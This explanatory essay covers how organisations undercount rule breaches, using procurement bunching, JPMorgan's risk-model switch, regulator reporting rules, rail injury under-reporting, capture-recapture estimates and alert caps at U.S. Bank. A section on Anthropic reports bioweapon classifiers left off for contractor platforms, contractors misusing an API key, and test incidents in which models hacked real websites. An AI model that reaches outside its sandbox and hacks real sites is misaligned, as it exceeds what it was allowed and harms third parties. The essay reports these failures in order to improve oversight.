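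*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) examined Czech public purchasing after a reform introduced new thresholds for a contract's expected value. Below the thresholds, officials could choose which firms to invite to bid, and above them they had to hold an open competition. Contracts bunched just below the thresholds. The study could compare this with the period before the thresholds existed, which makes the bunching harder to explain as a natural preference for certain prices. It probably wasn't harmless rounding either, because the study also linked the manipulation to a roughly threefold rise in the chance that a contract went to a firm with anonymous owners.

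An official can get a contract under a limit by splitting the job in two, trimming it, or recording a low estimate. All three produce much the same bunching just below the limit, so someone has to read the files to tell which was used.

The same test works on exceptions. The auditor sorts them by length, sets aside the groups on either side of the threshold, and uses the remaining groups to estimate how many exceptions those two should contain. Here is an invented year's record from a bank with the 14-day rule:

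| Length in days | Exceptions recorded | Expected from the trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 5–7 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 8–10 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| 11–13 | 47 | 23 | +24 |
| 14–16 | 7 | 19 | −12 |
| 17–19 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20–22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 23–25 | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| 26–28 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Away from the threshold, each group is about a fifth smaller than the one before it. Starting from the 29 exceptions of 8 to 10 days, that trend predicts about 23 in the next group and 19 in the one after. The bank recorded 47 and 7. If exceptions arise independently, a count expected to be 23 typically varies by about √23, or roughly 5, so an excess of 24 is far more than chance would normally produce.

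Twelve of the extra exceptions match the twelve missing from the group just above the line. Perhaps those teams asked for 13 days when they would otherwise have asked for 15. That may be honest, since the threshold should encourage teams to finish repairs before day 14. The other twelve are more suspicious. Only six exceptions are missing elsewhere, all from the 23-to-25-day group, as would happen if teams had split each of six exceptions of about 24 days into two of about 12. The total is also consistent with splitting, because the bank recorded 203 exceptions against an expected 197.

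Real records are never this neat, and a gap of six in a group of ten could easily be chance. The auditor should next read the 47 files and look for pairs from the same team with adjoining dates. The auditor should also check a year before the 14-day rule existed, because people plan in weeks and a cluster near a fortnight may be older than the rule. Finding no cluster doesn't prove that exceptions weren't split, since a team that cuts a 24-day exception into four six-day ones leaves no cluster near the line.

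### A new risk model at JPMorgan

Bunching appears when the limit and the method of measuring against it stay the same. In 2012, staff at JPMorgan Chase changed the method.

The London office of the bank's Chief Investment Office lost more than $6 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, as Compliance Week reported when senators questioned the bank's executives. Credit derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers default. The bank had set several limits on the portfolio, including one on value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. For example, if the one-day figure at the 95% level is $95 million, the model predicts a larger loss on about one trading day in 20.

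According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the office's value-at-risk exceeded its own limit of $95 million in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over a limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million, which resembled an exception but came after the breach. At the end of January the office switched to a new value-at-risk model, which cut the measured risk by about half. The breach ended, and the office could take on more risk without reaching the limit.

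In April the bank reported that the office's value-at-risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. On 10 May it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million. The office's limit was $95 million, so whether its average was within the limit depended on which model the bank used.

The office had plausible reasons for the change. It thought the old model overstated its risk, the bank was preparing for new capital rules, and work on a replacement had begun in 2011. But the office pressed for quick approval while it was in breach, and the new model had serious errors. The bank's own task force later found that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the mistake probably halved one of the model's main inputs.

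The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses* describes a habit of pushing for a new model when a trade ran into a limit, instead of changing the trade. A commentary published by Common Dreams (2013) called the model part of an extensive effort to cover up the breaches. The timing supports some suspicion, though a bank that sincerely believed its old model was too strict might also have waited to replace it until it began to restrict trades. The bank could have addressed the suspicion by running both models side by side for a few months and reporting both results. The office also changed how it valued its positions. The Hill cites a bank spreadsheet from March that put the year's losses at $161 million under the new method and $593 million under the old one.

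The total number of breaches nevertheless rose. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported 6 breaches of the office's risk limits in the second half of 2011, 170 in the first three months of 2012 and 160 in April alone. The new model affected only value-at-risk, and the portfolio kept breaching other limits. By mid-April it exceeded one limit on its exposure to credit prices by more than 1,000%. A reader who followed only value-at-risk would have seen the problem disappear in February and would have needed the full list of breaches to see that it was getting much worse.

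The bank routinely reported the full list of breaches to managers, risk staff and traders. According to the Senate report, as quoted by Common Dreams, this led to no in-depth review and no immediate requirement to reduce the risk. A limit exceeded for four days can be counted as four breaches or one, so a manager could dismiss a total of 330 as a few continuing problems counted repeatedly. Listing how long each breach lasted and how far it exceeded the limit would have made that harder.

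### Leaving the threshold to the firm

JPMorgan's limits were numerical, but for years Australian law required financial firms to report "significant" breaches of their obligations and mostly left each firm to decide which breaches qualified. The firm had to consider how often similar breaches had occurred, what clients might lose, whether it could still provide its services, and whether the breach showed that its compliance arrangements were inadequate. It had to report a significant breach within ten business days of becoming aware of it.

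The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) examined how this worked at 12 financial groups, including the four largest banks. Its *Review of Selected Financial Services Groups' Compliance with the Breach Reporting Obligation* (2018) covered 715 significant breaches, which had cost customers about A$500 million. Firms took an average of 1,517 days, more than four years, to identify a breach for investigation after it occurred. The major banks then took an average of 150 days from starting an investigation to reporting the breach. Firms reported 110 of the 715 breaches after the ten-day deadline.

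A firm's view of what was significant therefore affected when it reported a breach as well as whether it did. While an investigation was open, the firm could say it hadn't yet decided whether there was anything to report. ASIC also couldn't tell from the 715 reports how many other breaches the firms had judged insignificant, because firms didn't have to report those.

Since October 2021, the law has automatically treated some breaches as significant, including misleading conduct, breaches that cause clients material loss, and breaches of most rules that carry civil penalties. Firms must also report any investigation into a possible significant breach that lasts more than 30 days, whatever they conclude.

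Firms sent ASIC more than 8,800 reports in the first nine months. The 12 groups in the earlier review had together reported about 180 significant breaches a year. The ratio between the two figures means little because they cover different sets of firms, but most of the increase probably comes from the rule, since conduct is unlikely to have worsened enough in 2021 to explain much of it.

Reports to ASIC rose to about 16,800 in the year to June 2023, then fell by about a quarter to about 12,300 the following year. Two rule changes in 2023 may have contributed to the fall. ASIC clarified when a firm can put several breaches in one report, which is allowed if the conduct is similar and the root cause is the same. In October, it also excused firms from reporting certain minor breaches that they fixed quickly. Either change could reduce the number of reports without any improvement in conduct.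 To separate the effects of these changes from any improvement, a reader would need the number of breaches in each report and a recount of the earlier year under the later rule.

The fixed list gives a firm less room to find reasons not to report. It also produces many trivial reports, which take time to write and may make the serious ones harder to notice. A board choosing between the two approaches has to decide whether it would rather receive too many reports or trust the firm's managers to choose what to report. If those managers have a target for significant breaches, the fixed list looks much safer.

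### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a failure that shows most clearly how hard it is to decide what counts as one deviation. Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, programs that check conversations and stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It began releasing models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 no classifier checked anything sent through the platforms on which contractors talk to the models and judge their answers.

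The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have found the problem by reading the usual logs.

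In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for partners who would need access with fewer safeguards. It would vet them carefully to make up for the missing protection, and anyone who passed would have had an exception. The flag in effect gave the same access to tens of thousands of people without anyone having granted it.

Whether this is one deviation or many depends on the unit being counted. There was one mistaken flag, which suggests one entry. The flag disabled two controls, blocking and logging, so two entries would also be reasonable. A strict reader could add an entry for each new model that went onto the platforms without its classifiers, or for each of the 133 million exchanges.

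Recording this failure as one entry seems most useful, because one cause needs one investigation and one repair. But a board that sees only the count will misjudge how this failure compares with others. The 133 million exchanges over eleven months come to about 400,000 a day. If another developer had the same daily traffic and two gaps of one day each, it would have two deviations but only about 800,000 unprotected exchanges, or 0.6% as many.

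Duration and exposure still don't show whether anyone came to harm. Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same systems, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations that might be useful for both good and bad purposes.

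This is fairly reassuring about the 62, since staff read all of them. The random 30 are weaker evidence. Even if none of them showed misuse, the formula for clean samples used for the Dallas audit gives an upper limit of about 10% on the rate of misuse across all the exercises. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job in this kind of role at one of its vendors. The review also relied on Claude Sonnet 5 to detect harmful content. To estimate how much the model missed, a person would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

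Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that long use of a model is more dangerous than a single conversation, but argues that someone stuck on one step may need only one good answer. The shortness of the conversations therefore makes serious harm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

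The same platforms had another failure. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that gives software direct access to the models, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Someone who wanted a low count could merge the two failures as "weaknesses in contractor platforms". The failures belong in separate entries because they had different causes, and fixing the flag would not have stopped the contractors.

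The table puts both beside the late evaluations of 2024:

| Event at Anthropic | Entries | Duration | Exposure | Severity, as Anthropic judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late round of evaluations | 1 | 3 days | One round of tests | Minimal risk |
| Missing classifiers | 1 | About 11 months | About 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges | Very unlikely to have raised real-world risk |
| Misused API key | 1 | Several weeks | A few contractors | No theft of model weights or customer data |

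Counting these as three deviations would treat them as equal. The last column doesn't separate them very well either, because it contains the company's own judgements, and companies usually find reasons to think their failures did little damage. Duration and exposure are easier for an outsider to check. thezvi was struck more by the duration and scale of such mistakes, which a count leaves out, than by the mistake itself.

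Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has also since raised its rating of the risk its models posed that February from "very low" to low. JPMorgan similarly restated its value-at-risk in May 2012. Deviation counts should be revised in the same way. An entry that appears only in 2026 should also be added to the 2025 figures, or the 2025 count will omit the deviation even though most of the unprotected traffic occurred that year.

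Another disclosure shows the problem of units on a larger scale. Anthropic (2026) reported three incidents from tests of its models' hacking abilities, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which the model could have obtained internet access. thezvi describes the three as cases of hacking real websites. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. A good entry would give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts, and the number of separate faults that left the barrier between the model and the internet open. Reporting only the four incidents would leave out how often the barrier was missing, but counting all 141,000 transcripts as serious incidents would be misleading, since in nearly all of them the scan found no such attack.

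### When an AI developer changes its own rule

AI developers write their own frameworks and can change them at short notice, so a reader needs to compare the dates of changes with the dates of releases. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that defined which attackers its ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. The standard covers how the company protects its more dangerous models from theft. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision and referred readers to the policy's changelog.

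Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. If its defences against a sophisticated insider without government backing were inadequate, that would have been a deviation under the old footnote but not under the new one. This doesn't mean that the defences were inadequate or that Anthropic changed the footnote to avoid a breach, since a company may reasonably conclude that no defence available to it would stop a skilled employee with legitimate access. But because the footnote changed before the standard was first applied, readers shouldn't take a clean record under the new text as evidence that the company would have met the old one.

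A change in 2026 is harder to dismiss as minor. The policy's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in May that the revision was meant to track the threat more closely. According to The Next Web, the August report says that the company's models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Crossing a threshold isn't a deviation, but failing to do what the policy then requires would be, so a higher threshold removes some possible deviations in advance.

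thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. The objection is to how easily they do it, above all when a particular release is about to cross the line. Developers made these commitments so that they would keep to them even when a breach looked harmless, and a developer that rewrites the threshold whenever a crossing looks harmless has kept very little of the commitment.

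Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online and publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so a reader can judge each release against both the current text and the text in force six months earlier, and report both results.

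## Finding deviations that were settled informally or never recorded

An auditor can check how a deviation was labelled or counted only if somebody recorded it. Many deviations are never recorded, usually for ordinary reasons. A supervisor speaks privately to the person responsible, or somebody repairs the fault the same afternoon and sees no point in filling in a form. A manager promises to deal with it, then either does so or forgets. Sometimes the person who noticed isn't sure that the event counts, or worries that reporting it will hurt their career.

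Informal resolution is often sensible. One example is the clerk who released £60,000 without a second approver. If the payment was genuine, a colleague checked it that afternoon and the clerk understands the mistake, a formal investigation would mostly add delay and resentment. But when branches settle these mistakes informally, head office can't see that clerks at six other branches made the same one that month, perhaps because the payment screen is confusing.

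Informal handling suits a deviation when nobody disputes the facts, the harm is small, and someone has already put it right. It is much less suitable when the person settling the matter also benefits from a low count. Either way, a line in a log should record the date, the rule, what went wrong and who settled it. The entry takes about a minute to write and helps someone notice when the same problem keeps happening. Staff can then settle small matters quickly while the organisation still counts them, which is roughly the approach the UK's financial regulator took to complaints.

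### The complaints British firms did not have to report

Complaints can drop out of a record in the same way as deviations, though they are not deviations themselves, since a customer can complain about a firm that followed every rule. Until mid-2016, a British financial firm that resolved a complaint to the customer's satisfaction by the end of the business day after it arrived could skip the formal reply and leave the complaint out of the figures it sent to the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

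The FCA's *Improving complaints handling, feedback on CP14/30 and final rules* (2015) estimated that this exemption left most complaints unreported. The unreported share also seemed to vary widely between firms, so a firm could look better than its rivals only because it closed more complaints by the deadline. Some of the firms and consumer groups the FCA consulted said the exemption also encouraged staff to rush complaints that needed more thought.

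From 30 June 2016 firms had to report every complaint. The FCA still allowed informal handling and extended the time for it to three business days. Afterwards, the firm had to send the customer a short standard message saying they could still take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms.

Firms reported 2.05 million complaints for the first half of 2016, according to the FCA's *Aggregate complaints data*, and 3.04 million for the second half, according to the next edition of the FCA's *Aggregate complaints data*. Figures from the FCA for early 2017 are the first in which every firm used the new rule:

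| Complaints, in millions | January–June 2016 (old rule) | July–December 2016 (mostly new rule) | January–June 2017 (new rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment protection insurance | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Everything else | 1.12 | 2.15 | 2.21 |
| Total | 2.05 | 3.04 | 3.32 |

The total rose by 48% in half a year, yet customers were probably complaining less. The FCA estimated, using figures from large banking groups that received about 55% of all complaints, that the total would have fallen by about 14% if the new rule had applied throughout 2016. That implies about 3.5 million complaints in the first half of the year (3.04 million ÷ 0.86), so the published 2.05 million left out about 1.5 million, or two in five.

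The row for payment protection insurance supports this reading. Banks had sold these policies, which were supposed to cover loan repayments, so badly that they were still paying out well over a billion pounds in compensation every six months. Firms closed 43% of all complaints within three days, but 63% of those about other products, which implies that they closed hardly any of the payment protection complaints that quickly. The old exemption therefore can't have hidden many of these complaints, and their number fell slightly when it ended, while complaints about everything else nearly doubled. If customers had just become more willing to complain, both counts should have risen.

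The hidden complaints were not trivial either. Firms agreed with the customer in 60% of cases under the new rule, up from 57% before. The share of reported complaints about administration and customer service also rose, from 27% in the first half of 2016 to 38% a year later. Anyone using the old figures to decide what to fix would have paid too little attention to these areas.

The FCA estimated in 2015 that most complaints fell under the exemption. If that was right, firms should have closed more than half of all complaints within the new, longer limit, but they closed 43%. The FCA may have overestimated. But some critics had warned during the consultation that staff would define complaints more narrowly once every complaint counted. The FCA's definition covers only complaints about "material" distress, loss or inconvenience, which leaves staff some room for judgement. Perhaps they now record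 as "feedback" some of the matters that firms once settled by the next day.

When a counting rule changes, a board can ask for the previous period's count to be recalculated under the new rule, as Santander UK did in its *FCA Complaints Data*. The bank reported 153,794 complaints for the second half of 2016 and 154,738 for the first half, both counted under the new rule. Readers could see that customers had complained about as often as before without knowing how the rule had changed.

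### The injuries missing from the railway's record

The FCA could end its exemption for quickly resolved complaints because firms already had to keep track of them. At Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, many of the missing events had left no trace.

The law required Network Rail and its contractors to report any accident that left someone unable to do their full normal duties for more than three days, which the industry called a lost-time injury. A separate category covered major injuries, such as amputations and most fractures. In April 2010 the rail regulator noticed that Network Rail was reporting about one lost-time injury for every major injury, down from about three five years earlier. It seemed unlikely that the less serious injuries had really fallen so far while major injuries continued.

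Network Rail's chairman and the Unite union asked RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, to investigate. Its *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) used major injuries, which are harder to conceal, to estimate how many less serious ones to expect. It treated 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries per major injury as normal. A department with 50 major injuries should then have up to 150 lost-time injuries, so if it recorded only 60, as many as 90 are missing. For maintenance and infrastructure projects over five years, the review estimated that 500 to 600 injuries were missing, compared with 854 recorded, so about two in five were not recorded.

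The estimate for Network Rail depends heavily on the ratio of lost-time injuries to major injuries. Construction firms reported a ratio of only about two to one, which would make the estimate far lower. RSSB preferred the higher ratio partly because other industries also under-report their lighter injuries.

Better evidence came after the company reminded its staff and contractors of the rules in mid-2010. Within six months the ratio was back to 2.9 in maintenance and 2.5 in projects. Before the reminder, the company classed 32 of 835 recorded minor injuries as reportable. In the same months a year later, it classed 82 of 801 that way. Track work can't have become so much more dangerous in a year. The total number of recorded minor injuries hardly changed, which suggests that managers began to follow up injuries they already knew about, while those that workers kept to themselves may have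 stayed hidden.

Network Rail also reviewed five years of its own files and found a net 76 extra lost-time injuries across the company. The old records had too little detail, and it was too late to ask the people involved. An audit that only checked labels would have found perhaps one in seven of the injuries that RSSB thinks were missing.

RSSB interviewed 81 people or groups and set up a confidential reporting line to find out why accidents were missing from the records. It concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate, though often for everyday reasons. Some workers kept working while hurt, and their workmates covered for them. Others were due a few days off anyway and said nothing. Many believed that time off after an accident would count against them under the absence policy, which could end in dismissal. Their managers said they would normally not count those absences, and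 the most senior managers barely knew the policy existed.

Managers had their own reasons to keep accidents quiet. After every reportable accident, the injured person's section manager had to travel to London to see the director of maintenance. These meetings seem to have been group discussions about safety, but the managers expected a reprimand, and for some the journey alone was enough to discourage reporting. Staff noticed that senior managers who used to ask "How's the guy?" had begun to ask how long he would be off work.

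Contractors felt more pressure because they feared losing work. Some had an unwritten policy of not reporting, and some injured people were offered money to come back on light duties before the fourth day. Up to 80% of contractors' work was done by people on zero-hours contracts, who were hard to follow up after an injury. RSSB did not think bonuses at Network Rail were a significant cause of the under-reporting.

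Even honest staff failed to report injuries because of the form. It recorded how many days of work the person had missed, but the legal duty to report depended on how long they were unable to do their normal job. Someone who returned the next morning to answer telephones had missed no days, so the database did not mark the injury as reportable. A checker can find this sort of gap in an afternoon by comparing the form's questions with the wording of the rule.

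Of the 36 people who made useful calls to the confidential hotline, 31 thought that injuries were going unreported. This is weak evidence, because people had been asked to call about such cases. Some line managers deliberately kept the leaflet about the hotline from their staff, which is more revealing. Before a board takes few calls to a hotline as good news, it should ask a few dozen employees whether they have heard of it.

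### What two hospitals' injury logs left out

When a record is suspect, it can be checked against a second one. In the United States, most firms with at least ten employees must keep a log of work injuries, except those that need only first aid. Workers' compensation insurance pays for treatment and lost wages, and each claim begins with a first report of injury. In *Injured Workers' Underreporting in the Health Care Industry*, Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues studied two hospitals and two nursing homes in Massachusetts, and were able to compare the logs with the first reports for the hospitals.

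Between 1999 and 2002 the two hospitals logged 551 injuries, while the insurers' files held 1,538 first reports. The logs had 36% as many entries as the insurers' files, although one would expect them to have more, since many injuries never lead to a claim. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because a first report can concern an injury that needed only first aid and so didn't have to be logged. The study compared totals and did not match individual injuries, so it can't show how large that part is.

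The types of injury differed too. Based on the study's percentages, the logs listed about 16 slips, trips and falls, compared with about 240 in the insurers' files. The logs listed about 7 assaults, compared with about 112. Whoever kept the logs may have filed some falls under "other", but even if all of the roughly 150 "other" entries were falls, the total would still be well short of the insurers' count.

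Comparing the two hospitals with others would not have exposed the missing injuries. One hospital logged 9 injuries a year per 100 full-time staff and the other logged 6, while the national rate was 8.8. That rate comes from the same kind of log, so if hospitals everywhere leave out falls and assaults, a log that omits them looks normal.

Galizzi and colleagues also surveyed staff at one of the hospitals and both nursing homes. The staff described 79 serious injuries at work and had reported 63% of them, even though 96% of the staff knew that a reporting policy existed. The most common reason for not reporting an injury was that it "was not serious enough", and about a third thought that injuries just happen to people in their line of work. Almost a third feared that a compensation claim could lead to discrimination, a missed promotion or the loss of their job.

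Long hours and lack of time were the strongest predictors of not reporting an injury, though 79 injuries are too few to estimate with much confidence how strong they were. Reporting also often achieved little. Nobody did anything in 34% of cases, and the employer made the work safer or gave time off in only 10%. Someone who spends half an hour on a form and never hears back may reasonably not bother the next time.

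Only about a third of the staff answered the first survey, and those who did tended to have less strained jobs. Since people in more strained jobs seem less likely to report, the true reporting rate may well have been below 63%.

### Estimating what neither list caught

If a checker can match individual events between two lists, they can estimate from the overlap how many events are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

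Suppose a department's formal log holds 40 deviations for the year. Someone independent goes through emails, repair tickets and customers' complaints and finds 30, of which 12 are also in the log:

| | Found by the independent source | Not found by it |
|---|---|---|
| In the formal log | 12 | 28 |
| Not in the log | 18 | ? |

The log contains 12 of the 30 events that the independent source found, or 40%. If it caught 40% of everything, its 40 entries imply 100 deviations in all. In symbols:

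**total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of events on both. Together the lists contain 58 different events, so an estimated 42 events are on neither list.

This simple version runs a little high when the numbers are small, and it breaks down completely if the lists have nothing in common, because m is then zero. The Chapman estimate corrects most of the error:

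**total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31 ÷ 13 − 1 ≈ 97**

With an overlap of only 12, the estimate depends a good deal on chance. The usual variance formula for the Chapman estimate gives a 95% interval of about 65 to 129. The department therefore can't tell whether it had 97 deviations or 80, but it can be fairly confident that the 40 in its log are well short of the total.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an event more or less likely to be on the other. In most workplaces this is false, because a conspicuous event gets onto every list. For example, the department might really have had 100 deviations, 20 serious and 80 minor. Each list includes 18 of the serious ones. The log also includes 22 of the minor ones and the independent source 12, so the lists hold 40 and 30 events, as before. But now they share about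 16 serious events and 3 minor ones. The formula divides 1,200 by about 19.5 and gives 62, far below the true 100.

The estimate is too low when the same events tend to reach both lists. The checker can partly correct this by estimating serious and minor events separately, which in the example gives the correct counts of 20 and 80. The estimate is also too low if entries on one list lead to entries on the other, as when staff open a repair ticket whenever they make a log entry.

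The estimate can also be too high. If managers treat a repair ticket as a substitute for a log entry, an event on one list is less likely to be on the other, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Poor matching has the same effect. If an event is logged as "unapproved payment, 3 March" but called "the Henderson thing" in an email, a checker may count it as two. Missing 3 of the 12 matches would raise the Chapman estimate from 97 to 126. The checker also has to remove anything that was not a deviation and make sure both lists cover the same months and rules.

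Common causes probably outweigh substitution in most organisations, so 97 is more likely to be too low than too high. This is a guess about typical workplaces, and a department with a strong habit of quiet repairs could easily be an exception. The estimate also leaves out events that could not have reached either list, such as a skipped check that nobody noticed.

RSSB describes a partial comparison of this kind on the railway. Eight contractors and trade bodies supplied records of 3,316 incidents from their own databases, and only 33% of those incidents were also in the industry's shared system. Most of the others should have been. Contractors said that they often had no way to see what the shared system held about their own incidents, so nobody could notice the gap.

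### Informal outreach at Anthropic

At an AI developer, the record of suspected breaches begins with a *noncompliance report*, a staff member's formal report that the company may have broken its frontier safety framework. Anthropic's February 2026 noncompliance policy also encourages staff to raise concerns informally. An informal concern does not count as a "report", and it starts no investigation until someone files one.

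AI developers have good reason to offer this informal route. An engineer might notice that a test ran without one of the usual safeguards and be unsure whether the framework required it. Most people would rather ask a question than accuse their employer of breaking its own rules. If their only choice is a formal report, some will decide, as the nurses in Massachusetts did, that the matter isn't serious enough. An informal conversation can quickly settle a misunderstanding or give the engineer the confidence to file.

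It may also feel safer. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, cites US securities cases in which 95% of people who suffered retaliation had first reported internally. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most whistleblowers go to their employer first (75% of the successful ones in 2021, by the same account). But someone who has seen such numbers may want to test the reaction before making a report under their own name. Anthropic also accepts anonymous reports through an outside service, which helps with fear but not with doubt about whether the matter counts.

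Settling deviations informally can lower the formal count even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the engineer mentions the missing safeguard to a manager, who has it restored by the evening. The engineer has got what they wanted and has no reason to file a report. Nobody investigates how long the safeguard was missing or whether other tests lacked it too. The company may have broken its framework, but the year's count of noncompliance reports doesn't change, and a quarterly board update that covers only reports would omit the incident.

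The better the informal route works, the more deviations staff will settle without a formal report, so a fall in reports may only mean that staff have found a friendlier way to raise problems.

Anthropic could fix this by counting the informal contacts and how many of them become reports. Whoever receives a contact would note the date, the part of the framework it concerned and what happened next, without a name. Here are two invented years:

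| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts | 20 | 50 |
| Contacts that became reports | 10 | 5 |
| Reports filed without an earlier contact | 5 | 3 |
| Total reports | 15 | 8 |
| Total concerns raised | 25 | 53 |
| Share of contacts that became reports | 50% | 10% |

Staff raised twice as many concerns but turned far fewer of them into formal reports, so someone who saw only the reports would think the number of problems had nearly halved. The company may have published a confusing new version of its framework, with most of the contacts being simple questions, or managers may have become very good at keeping problems out of the formal record. To find out, a reviewer who does not answer to those managers can read the notes on the 45 contacts that did not lead to a report and judge how many described a deviation. If 12 did, the formal record left out more deviations than it included.

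The two-list formula won't help here, because contacts lead to reports and the lists are anything but independent.

Engineers who know that someone is writing down every conversation may stop having them, so the notes should carry no names and nobody should have a target, high or low, for the number of contacts. The person who receives a concern should write the note, since the person who raised it has already done their part.

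The FCA's complaints rule requires a British bank that settles a complaint informally to tell the customer in writing that they can still go to the ombudsman. Anthropic could easily add a similar message after every informal contact, telling the staff member that the company has treated the matter as settled without a report and that they can still file one. The engineer with the missing safeguard would then have to decide whether to file a report, and might well decide that an evening's repair was enough.

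According to AIWI, the version of the policy that Anthropic published in December 2025 made it the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring how well its internal reporting system works, though it did not specify what it would measure. AIWI suggests measuring the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the people who reported were. These measures all depend on formal reports, so a company could publish them all and still leave out concerns that staff raised only in conversation.

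## Checking whether monitoring was cut back

Some deviations don't appear in any log, email or repair ticket because nobody noticed them. Organisations use monitoring, such as software that flags unusual payments or reviewers who check samples of recordings, to catch events that staff don't report. Cutting this monitoring lowers the count, usually without leaving a file for an auditor to reopen.

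A bank can cut its monitoring in several ways. It can raise the score at which its software flags a payment, or leave a product or a group of customers out of the monitoring. It can cap the alerts, so that the software passes on only, say, the 500 most suspicious payments each month. It can employ fewer people to read the alerts, or cancel the tests that would show what the monitoring misses.

Caps are especially misleading because they keep the number of alerts from changing when conduct does. If twice as many payments look suspicious, software with a fixed threshold raises about twice as many alerts, but software capped at 500 still raises 500. An alert total that hardly changes from month to month may mean that someone has set a cap.

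Less monitoring is sometimes justified. Many alerts are false alarms, and a bank that investigated every odd payment would spend most of its time on innocent customers. A bank can reasonably raise its threshold for alerts if it has checked how much it will miss.

### Figures to ask for beside the count

A reader needs four figures to interpret a count that comes from monitoring: how much activity the organisation monitored, how many alerts this raised, how many of those alerts someone reviewed, and how many deviations turned up in *below-threshold testing*, in which investigators sample cases that fell just below the alert threshold and examine them as though the software had flagged them.

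Suppose a bank's software scores every payment for how suspicious it looks. Each year the bank takes the 1,600 highest-scoring payments, sets aside those that raised an alert, and tests a random tenth of the rest. In the second year it raises its threshold:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments monitored | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts raised | 600 | 300 |
| Alerts reviewed | 600 | 300 |
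| Deviations found | 120 | 90 |
| Payments tested below the threshold | 100 of 1,000 | 130 of 1,300 |
| Deviations in the test | 5 | 8 |
| Estimated deviations missed | 50 | 80 |
| Estimated total | 170 | 170 |

The number of deviations found fell by a quarter. The share of reviewed alerts that proved to be deviations rose from 20% to 30%, but only because the bank stopped reviewing the weaker alerts. A manager could still present that rise as better targeting. The tests suggest that clerks broke the rules as often as before.

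These estimates are rough, because five and eight are small numbers. By the Wilson formula used for Dallas, the bank could have missed about 20 to 110 deviations in the first year and about 40 to 150 in the second. The test also can't find deviations among payments that scored too low to reach the top 1,600.

How much activity is monitored matters because unmonitored activity raises no alerts. The contractor conversations at Anthropic, for example, ran for eleven months without classifiers or logging.

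### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

US banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. A bank that fails to report one has broken the rules, but it won't record the deviation if nobody looks at the transaction. For at least five years, managers at U.S. Bank, the country's fifth-largest bank, limited how many transactions anyone looked at.

*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and *Complaint* (2018), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, set out the case. The bank's software had two tools. One scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, and the other applied 22 rules for detecting particular warning signs. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500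 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. Another setting stopped the rules from generating a new alert on any account that had one in the previous 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report.

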